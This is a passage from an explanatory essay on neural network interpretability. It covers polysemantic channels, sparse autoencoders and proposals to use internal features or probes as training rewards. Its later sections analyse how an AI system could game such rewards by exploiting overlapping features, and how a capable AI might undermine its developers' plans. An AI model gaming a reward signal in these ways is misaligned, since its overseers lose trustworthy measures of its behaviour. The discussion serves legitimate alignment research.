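An invented case shows why this leaves the output unchanged. Suppose a channel responds to clocks through a digit detector, to cauliflowers through a floret detector, and to both through a detector for round outlines. The first three columns give the contributions of these detectors:

| Photograph | Digits | Florets | Outline | Original $c$ | Clock $c_1$ | Cauliflower $c_2$ | Residual $c_3$ |
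|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Cauliflower | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The two relevance vectors have a similarity of 9/25, or 0.36, so the channel counts as polysemantic. Both new concept channels include the outline's contribution of 3, and subtracting the residual removes the duplicate. The original channel's value is still 7 in both cases, and the rest of the network runs as before.

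### Channel 1660

Hesse and colleagues found that channel 1660 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 matters for the classes "digital clock" and "cauliflower". The similarity between its relevance vectors is 0.47, just below the threshold. When they maximized the channel with Fel and colleagues' method, which fixes the strength of each frequency, the resulting image contained both cauliflower patterns and parts of digital clocks.

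After the split, the first new channel responded to photographs of clocks about as strongly as the original had and hardly at all to cauliflowers. The second did the opposite. The channels' optimized pictures also separated the two concepts better, but the clock channel's picture still contained faint cauliflower patterns. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the two channels still share connections that the method did not assign to either concept, like the outline detector's in the example.

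They then split every channel in that layer that met their definition and tested the results on new photographs of the relevant classes. The figures are average activations as a percentage of the original channel's:

| Photographs of | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First concept | 114 | −9 | 0 |
| Second concept | −21 | 125 | 0 |

These averages show a clear separation on photographs. (By the formula for $c$, the first two figures minus the third should equal 100 in each row, but they come to 105 and 104. Hesse and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

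The cauliflower traces are more interesting because the residual channel's average is 0. On photographs, the shared connections seem to contribute almost nothing overall, perhaps because positive and negative contributions cancel. If so, a search can upset that balance by strengthening the patterns that raise the clock channel and avoiding those that lower it. The method also leaves all earlier layers unchanged, so a detector that feeds the clock channel may itself respond to cauliflowers.

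The published pictures come from a single channel, so they can't show how often splitting gives a cleaner image. The definition is also limited to pairs of labelled classes. It would miss a concept without a class of its own, like the faces that Yosinski and colleagues found, unless the concept was important for a suitable class. Hesse and colleagues expect repeated splitting to handle channels with three or more concepts, but they did not test this.

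### Neurons against random directions

Splitting a neuron assumes that the neuron is a sensible place to start. A layer's activations form a vector, and each neuron is one direction in that space. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues questioned whether those directions were special. They compared the held-out images that most activated individual neurons with those that scored highest along random directions. For both handwritten digits and photographs, the top images for each neuron and each random direction appeared to share some property, such as a round stroke in the upper part of a digit. They concluded that the information is in the space as a whole, not in individual neurons.

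Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement by eye with a count. They used images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to about 1,200 concepts, from colours to objects. For each unit, they selected the regions with the strongest 0.5% of its activations and compared them with the marked regions $L$ for each concept:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}$$

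$M$ is the set of pixels that the unit selects, so the score is the overlap between the two sets divided by the area of their union. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept was above 0.04.

They then applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. A rotation keeps all the information, and the next layer could undo it exactly. Even so, the rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts. Smaller rotations caused a smaller drop. If concepts were equally easy to find in every direction, the number should have stayed about the same.

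Both observations can be right. Photographs with similar activations tend to score highly together along any direction, so a person who looks only at the top few will often find a common theme. Bau and colleagues required a match with a named concept across a whole dataset, which is harder to achieve by chance. Their test provides stronger evidence, but it can't detect concepts that nobody labeled.

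The result shows that neurons are better than random directions, but not that each neuron represents a single concept. Suppose a neuron selects 100 pixels, half on cats and half on cars, and the dataset has 500 cat pixels. Its overlap with "cat" is 50 pixels out of 550, or 0.09, so this mixed neuron still counts as a cat detector.

The result also does not rule out better directions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Klindt and colleagues in which linear combinations of neurons were, on average, more interpretable than individual neurons. The 2025 paper also reports that people found sparse codes for words much easier to interpret than an older way of compressing the same data. The question is still open for language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) challenges the common belief that tracing what a model computes requires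 abandoning neurons.

### Learning the directions

A sparse autoencoder looks for better directions without labels. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract many interpretable features from a language model with a single layer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The autoencoder takes the layer's activations $h$ and rewrites them as

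$$\hat h=b+\sum_i z_i(h)\,d_i,\qquad z_i(h)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot h+c_i)$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned feature direction, and $z_i$ is the strength of that feature in the current input. The vectors $w_i$ and the constants $b$ and $c_i$ are also learned. Training minimizes

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

averaged over many inputs. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero.

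The earlier two-neuron layer shows why the penalty can help an autoencoder find the right directions. A cat of strength 1 produced the activations (0.8, −0.6). Reconstructing them along the neuron axes takes strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, which total 1.4. Reconstructing them along a single "cat" direction takes a strength of only 1. The penalty is therefore smaller with the cat direction, even though both reconstructions are perfect.

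Activation maximization can target $z_i$ instead of the neuron, with the gradient passing back through the autoencoder's first layer and then through the network to the pixels. The resulting image depends on $w_i$, the direction the autoencoder uses to compute $z_i$, rather than on $d_i$, the direction it uses to reconstruct the activations. The two directions can differ. *ADAPT* uses this target in language models, searching for prompts instead of images.

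### Do the images become cleaner?

The clearest examples come from the early layers of InceptionV1. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton shows the optimized image and dataset examples for a learned feature next to those for the neuron most involved in representing it. One feature responds to a gradual change in brightness. Earlier attempts to classify the matching neuron had failed, and the autoencoder splits it into features for brightness changes in several orientations, colour contrasts and more complex stripe patterns.

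One neuron in layer mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represents it mainly with one feature for each curve and a third that responds to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose. This supports Gorton's suspicion and shows that the apparent number of concepts in a neuron can depend on the sparsity penalty.

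Gorton thinks the examples represent a general trend but doesn't try to prove it. The examples also come from layers where features are curves or edges, which are easy to recognize in a small picture.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, then applied sparse autoencoders to layers mixed4a to mixed4e, the last of which contains the cat-and-car unit 55. These autoencoders keep the 32 strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero. Bozoukov describes the optimized images as very abstract and hard to interpret without dataset examples, though the images and examples usually agree. Depth alone may not explain the abstraction, since Olah and colleagues obtained recognizable curves, fur and cats from neurons in the same layers, although those were selected cases.

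Bozoukov also found that mixed4b has separate features for animals facing left and animals facing right, and that both feed into a feature for animal faces in the next layer. Autoencoder features can thus represent two facets separately in one layer and together in the next, much as Olah and colleagues found for neurons that detect dogs' heads.

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) maximized a learned feature near the output of a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on a small subset of ImageNet. The image developed from noise into circular shapes and then into objects with the texture of a golf ball. The result is clean, but the test was easy because the feature corresponds closely to one of the classes the network had to recognize.

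Another feature in the same network responded to both churches and petrol pumps. Flovik calls it a tower feature because the photographs that activate it most show tower-like structures. Reducing its influence on the class scores lowered the accuracy for petrol pumps but hardly changed it for churches, which the network can apparently recognize by other features. An optimized image could have suggested the tower, but only reducing the feature's influence could reveal that the network relies on it more for petrol pumps than for churches.

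*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one set of features for several vision models, then optimizes an image for each model to activate the same feature. Patterns that appear in only one model's image may be peculiar to that model. This resembles the earlier proposal to use a second copy of a network to check for interference, and it has the same weakness, because models trained on similar data may share their overlaps.

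None of these studies measures whether optimized images of learned features are cleaner than those of neurons. The pilot test by Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, comes closest, and it favoured features by a wide margin. But it relied on a language model's ratings, and some of the images' realism came from the generator. Many other studies don't optimize images. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) use real images to show what each feature means, then test that meaning by changing the feature's strength.

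### Missing, split and absorbed features

An autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, and each left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Some of what a mixed neuron responds to may therefore have no feature of its own, and no picture will show it. The problem could be worse for optimized images, because an autoencoder learns to reconstruct the activations of ordinary inputs. Researchers could report the reconstruction error on the optimized image. A large error would mean that the features are a poor description of how the network processes that image.

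The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how many it has room for. Templeton and colleagues found that autoencoders need to be larger to have features for rarer concepts. A small one might have a single feature for grocery stores, while a larger one might have separate features for shop fronts and produce. Shi and colleagues list this *feature splitting* among the documented failures of these methods. It can help visualization, since each facet gets its own picture. But it means the number of features an autoencoder finds in a neuron isn't the number of concepts the neuron represents. For example, Gorton's autoencoder divides a boundary detector into a general one and one that prefers fur, and it is hard to say whether these are two concepts or parts of one.

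*Absorption* is more troublesome. Suppose the network represents a poodle as "dog" plus "poodle", along two perpendicular directions of length 1. Describing a poodle with both features takes a total strength of 2, while a single feature that points halfway between them needs only 1.41. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower when the poodle feature absorbs part of "dog" and the dog feature stays at zero for poodles. For the dog feature to stay at zero, its reading vector has to respond negatively to something about poodles. A search on the dog feature would then avoid whatever distinguishes a poodle, and the picture would lack a facet that the network represents as a dog.

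### Good scores from random features

Another doubt is whether learned features are interpretable in the first place. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that the usual automatic interpretability scores do not separate features of trained language models from those of models with random weights. This is possible because text is sparse, in that any given word appears in few places, and even a random network may preserve enough of that structure for an autoencoder to recover it. A feature can therefore have a clear description even if the network has learned nothing.

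Shi and colleagues describe a related result by Korznikov and colleagues, who changed the autoencoder instead of the network. They kept the autoencoder's directions close to their random starting values, and it still scored almost as well as a fully trained one on several evaluations.

Scores for vision features have their own problems. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted an automatic score from language models to images. A captioning model describes each patch of an image. A language model reads the captions and activations from five images and guesses what the feature responds to. A language model then uses that guess to predict the activations on ten other images, five that strongly activate the feature and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

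Chiaburu and colleagues checked their score in a study with human participants, then compared it with common measures such as reconstruction accuracy and feature sparsity. These measures didn't correlate with the new score or with one another. An autoencoder that reconstructs activations well with few features may still have features that people can't interpret.

These results don't show that the InceptionV1 pictures are meaningless. A fair test would repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the network with random weights. If the features learned from that copy also produced clean pictures of curves, the pictures would be weak evidence of what the original network learned in training.

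### The directions still overlap

Even a perfect set of directions can't remove superposition, so a search on the correct direction for "cat" can still raise the reading by adding other features. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that some feature directions are bound to be polysemantic. An autoencoder's ReLU doesn't block the interference, because the search pushes the reading far above the threshold.

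One might try to prevent this mixture by penalizing all the other features in the objective. A penalty in the target's own layer could miss the mixture, because it can look the same there as a very strong target. The penalty would have to use an autoencoder in an earlier layer, where wheels and whiskers still have separate effects, and it would work only for the features that autoencoder represents.

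The strength of the activation matters as well as its direction. In a linear network, doubling a layer's activations would double everything that follows and leave the prediction unchanged. In a network with ReLUs, doubling them can push later neurons across their thresholds and change the prediction. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations that a photograph of a cougar produced in a hidden layer, the network classified it as a cheetah. They suggest that a direction keeps its meaning only within a range of strengths. Activation maximization often produces strengths outside the range that photographs produce, so a learned feature that has one clear meaning in every photograph can affect the network differently at those strengths.

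## Using an internal neuron or direction as a training target

Some researchers have proposed using a network's internal activations as a reward in training, instead of only searching for inputs that produce them. If a network already represents something people value, such as truthfulness or human wellbeing, nobody would have to define it in a formula. Activation maximization gives a reason for caution, because its images show what a unit responds to most when its activation is the only thing being optimized.

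### Byrnes's proposal

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) applies the idea to a hypothetical AI that is highly capable and learns much as a brain does. It would use a model of the world to imagine plans and a value function to score them. Byrnes suggests that developers let the system learn the concept "human flourishing" from human language, find the neurons that represent it, and edit the value function so that activating those neurons counts as extremely valuable. They might also set the value of everything else to zero.

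Byrnes compares this to a person who becomes fascinated by the moon because someone they greatly admire loves it. The person may collect moon-themed cards, volunteer as an astronaut and oppose anyone who wants to blow up the moon. In his simplified model, the value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts. A plan to recharge the battery would therefore score well if it included the thought that recharging will eventually increase flourishing.

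Finding the right neurons is difficult. One could record which neurons fire when someone in a video says "human flourishing", but these might represent a person saying the words rather than the concept. Byrnes would also check when else the neurons fire and what they connect to. The edit has to come after the system has learned the concept but before it is able and willing to undermine its developers' plans.

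Byrnes calls this the least bad plan he knows and says he can't tell whether it would lead to a good future. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he still lists it as an example of one of his two "sketchy" types of plan. Another 2023 post, *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, describes it as one of two plans that seem more specific and practical than the rest. Nobody can test the whole plan yet because the AI it describes does not exist.

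### Rewards from a language model's activations

Researchers have tried narrower versions on existing models. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions several methods that take a reward from a language model's internal states. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, describe one such experiment, which aimed to reduce hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) in the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT.

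A stronger model with web search can check such claims, but this is too expensive to do for every training step. Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a limited number and trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations. One probe finds factual claims in a text and another estimates whether each claim is false. When it flags a claim, Gemma can keep the claim, correct it or retract it. Two more probes grade the corrections and the retractions. The reward for each attempt is

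$$r=\text{legibility}\times\text{relevance}\times\text{probe score}$$

An untrained copy of Gemma scores legibility and relevance from the text. A garbled correction with a probe score of 0.95 and a legibility score of 0.1 therefore gets a reward below 0.1. A clear, relevant correction with a probe score of 0.7 can get a reward of 0.7. Reinforcement learning then changes Gemma's weights to make high-reward attempts more likely.

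After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This figure includes choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction or retraction. It has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer improve the text that follows | 35 |
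| Corrections and retractions resolve false claims | 13 |

The untrained model already achieved a reduction of about 31% when it used the same probes to find errors and inserted its own corrections, so much of the 58% comes from the surrounding system. The clearest effect of the reward on the model itself is the 10% reduction, although training also made its corrections and retractions more successful.

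Prasad and colleagues checked whether the model had met the training target through a shortcut. It still made about 63 claims per answer, so it had not just become more cautious. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. The trained model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, while its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by at most one point.

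Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with Gemma's own written ratings of its attempts. When each method chose among 256 attempts by the untrained model, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. This shows that the probes are better at identifying successful attempts, but not that training on them gives better results. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards with the probes for 300 steps and estimate that using Gemini would have cost about $344,000.

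Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final answers, so any consistent mistake it made could raise both the reward and the measured result. Prasad and colleagues checked many of its judgements by hand to reduce this risk.

### A robot reward that did not help

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a failure with features from a sparse autoencoder. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. The experiment used Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot. Some of its features seemed to track the task and its phases, and in a small pilot they were associated with success.

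The researchers left the model's weights unchanged. They generated several candidate action sequences and chose the one with the highest feature reward. This raised the reward well above that of randomly chosen sequences, but the robot succeeded in only one of four trials, the same as when choosing at random or by random features. The original model succeeded in all four trials, and the researchers' own sampling procedure succeeded in three.

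Four trials are too few to show that the feature reward did harm. Two methods that each succeed half the time would differ by at least two successes out of four in 29% of such comparisons, by chance alone. Still, the experiment gives no evidence that a much higher reward made the robot more successful.

The language model experiment may have worked better because its probes learned from graded examples of exactly the behaviour the reward was meant to encourage. A feature can be associated with success without causing it. For example, a feature that responds to a gripper near a cup will be active in most successful attempts to lift the cup, but a robot can keep its gripper there without lifting the cup.

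### From an optimized dog to optimized flourishing

The earlier experiments on images suggest an argument against such rewards. If the input that most activates a "dog" unit can be a blend of dogs and unrelated objects, the future that most activates a "flourishing" unit may contain little flourishing. People have drawn similar analogies in online debates about AI risk, but no one seems to have tested the idea directly. The discussion below is therefore mostly inference, and its numerical examples are invented.

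Rewarding an AI system for activating a polysemantic unit rewards it for producing any concept the unit responds to. Suppose a neuron has a loading of 0.8 on flourishing and 0.6 on advertisements for wellness products. With the same effort, the system can produce either 0.2 units of flourishing, for a reward of 0.16, or 1 unit of advertising, for a reward of 0.6. It would learn to advertise, even though the neuron responds more strongly to flourishing. When activation maximization searches for an image, a cat may be about as easy to produce as a car, but some concepts are much harder than others to bring about in the world.

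A system can similarly activate a multifaceted unit through whichever facet is easiest. Prasad and colleagues anticipated this problem, expecting good retractions to be easier to learn than good corrections because a retraction only has to identify the error and admit uncertainty. So they graded the two with separate probes and added a constraint that pushed the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. This solution requires knowing the facets in advance, and nobody has a complete list of them for "human flourishing".

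A concept can also leave out a facet that people would want to include. Byrnes thinks his AI might stop people from changing themselves into something that no longer closely matches "human flourishing", even if the differences were superficial.

Overlap between features can also raise the reward. In the earlier calculation with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the input that maximized the target's reading consisted mostly of other features. A reward read along the same direction would have the same maximum. How close training gets to that maximum depends on what the system can produce and how strongly training optimizes the reward.

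### What the system can produce

An image optimizer can set each pixel separately, but a robot can only change what its camera records by moving things in the world. The robot could therefore hardly produce the high-frequency noise that spoils many optimized images.

The difference is smaller for a language model, because the probe scores text that the model writes. The model can produce any sequence of tokens, including garbled text like the prompts that Thompson and colleagues found when they gave fluency little weight. The legibility score in the Goodfire experiment discourages such text, much as a regularizer discourages noise in an image, but it does not rule out a fluent correction that the probe wrongly scores highly.

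Byrnes's AI would score imagined plans, which the world constrains less than it constrains camera images. The system might deceive itself into believing that people are flourishing. Byrnes replies that the system would judge any plan to deceive itself by its current values. Someone who loves the moon, for example, would not choose to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon.

A commenter on Byrnes's post objects that people do something like this all the time. If the paper circle already counts as the moon under someone's current values, they will also want to keep the paper. The commenter's example is bodybuilders who inject oil to make their muscles look larger. Byrnes questions the example because people have all kinds of motivations, and bodybuilders may not be aiming for real muscle.

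The commenter's general point seems right regardless of what bodybuilders want. Byrnes's reply works when the value function distinguishes real flourishing from the substitute. If a plan activates the flourishing neurons through an overlapping feature, the current value function will rate the plan highly without any self-deception.

### Fixed and changing targets

Unlike activation maximization, training can change the unit itself. If the gradient passed through the activations of the model being trained, training could increase the reward by raising the unit's bias until it fired for every input, without improving the model's behaviour.

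Prasad and colleagues avoid this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy is run on the trained model's text, so the trained model can increase its reward only by writing different text. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, stresses that the gradient can't pass through the probes.

Freezing the copy keeps the target fixed, as in activation maximization, and training then in effect searches for text that activates it. The trained model is like an image generator trained to produce images that activate a chosen unit. Freezing doesn't remove polysemantic responses or overlap that were there from the start.

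*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that optimizing against any interpretability tool eventually degrades it. Goodfire answers with a test of its reward probes after training, in which using the probes to choose among 32 attempts worked about equally well with the original model's activations and the trained model's. A commenter on the post argues that connecting interpretability outputs to the reward could be very helpful for some AI designs, and compares this to compassion in the human brain.

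Goodfire's test is less reassuring if the activations had barely changed, because an old probe will still work on a model that is almost the same. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes several models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning with ordinary rewards. On a set of test prompts, the trained models' activations had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the original models. If Gemma's activations changed as little, Goodfire's result is weak evidence about what longer training would do.

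In Byrnes's plan, the AI's concept of "human flourishing" would keep changing because the AI would keep learning about the world. He expects that the associations that make up the concept may eventually no longer fit together. The AI would then somehow settle on what to value, and the plan gives people no control over the outcome.

### Probes compared with single neurons

A probe can combine many neurons, and it is trained on negative examples as well as positive ones. If a neuron responds both to flourishing and to wellness advertisements, a probe trained on examples of each can use other neurons to tell them apart. Prasad and colleagues also argue that a simple probe is safer than a large reward model. A large model can fit the same limited labels in many ways, some of which fail on new data, while a small probe that uses existing features can fit them in fewer ways.

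These advantages depend on the training examples. If the examples don't include a certain kind of bad output, the probe hasn't been trained to reject it. The robot experiment also shows that a reward from sparse autoencoder features can fail, although researchers often consider such features cleaner than neurons.

Prasad and colleagues' probes output a probability, which limits how much extra reward a model can get from extreme internal readings. Suppose a good answer gives a reading of 4 and a strange one gives 9. If the reward were the reading itself, the strange answer would get more than twice as much. The sigmoid function, the usual way to convert a reading to a probability, gives 0.982 and 0.9999, so the model gains little by switching to the strange answer. This helps only if good answers already score close to 1. If the best answer the model can write scores 0.6, a strange answer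 that scores 0.98 still gets a much higher reward.

Developers could also retrain the probe on the failures it rates most highly. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* discusses adversarial training as a similar remedy for image classifiers. For a reward probe, identifying the failures would require a judge more reliable than the probe. Gemini could judge factual claims, but no comparable judge exists for human flourishing.

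### How strongly training optimizes the target

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares human values to human faces. Image generators learn to draw faces without leaving out the nose, so an AI might also learn human values without losing something essential. The usual objection is that generators draw typical faces, whereas an AI searching for the most valuable future would be looking for an extreme, like the image a classifier rates as most face-like. Defenders of the comparison answer that an AI could plan the way generators draw, by sampling from plausible plans that also score well.

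Training can stay closer to sampling than to maximization. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes the proxy reward used in training from the true reward that the developers care about, and describes an optional penalty for moving away from a reference model. If $r(y)$ is the proxy reward for an output $y$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

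where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability of the output under the reference model. This has the same form as the distribution from which Zhou and colleagues sampled images.

Suppose half of the reference model's outputs are good and receive a reward of 1, while one in a million exploits overlap and receives 1.73, the figure from the earlier calculation. With $\lambda=0.1$, the trained model produces about one exploiting output for every 340 good ones. With $\lambda=0.05$, it produces more than four for every good one. Halving the strength of a penalty that works well can therefore make it fail. A safe strength is hard to find when nobody knows how rare the exploiting outputs are or how much reward they receive.

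A strong penalty also keeps the system's behavior close to the reference model's. This limitation may be acceptable for correcting facts, but it is more serious for someone who hopes an AI will find new ways to help people.

Choosing the best of several attempts is another mild form of optimization. In the Goodfire experiment, success kept improving up to 256 attempts. But if an output that exploits the probe appears once in a million attempts, 256 attempts will include one only about 0.03% of the time. Training can make such outputs more common once one appears. The success rate for corrections was still rising at step 360, so the experiment doesn't show when, if ever, further training would make the results worse. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that with more optimization, the model might learn to satisfy the probe without learning the behaviour.
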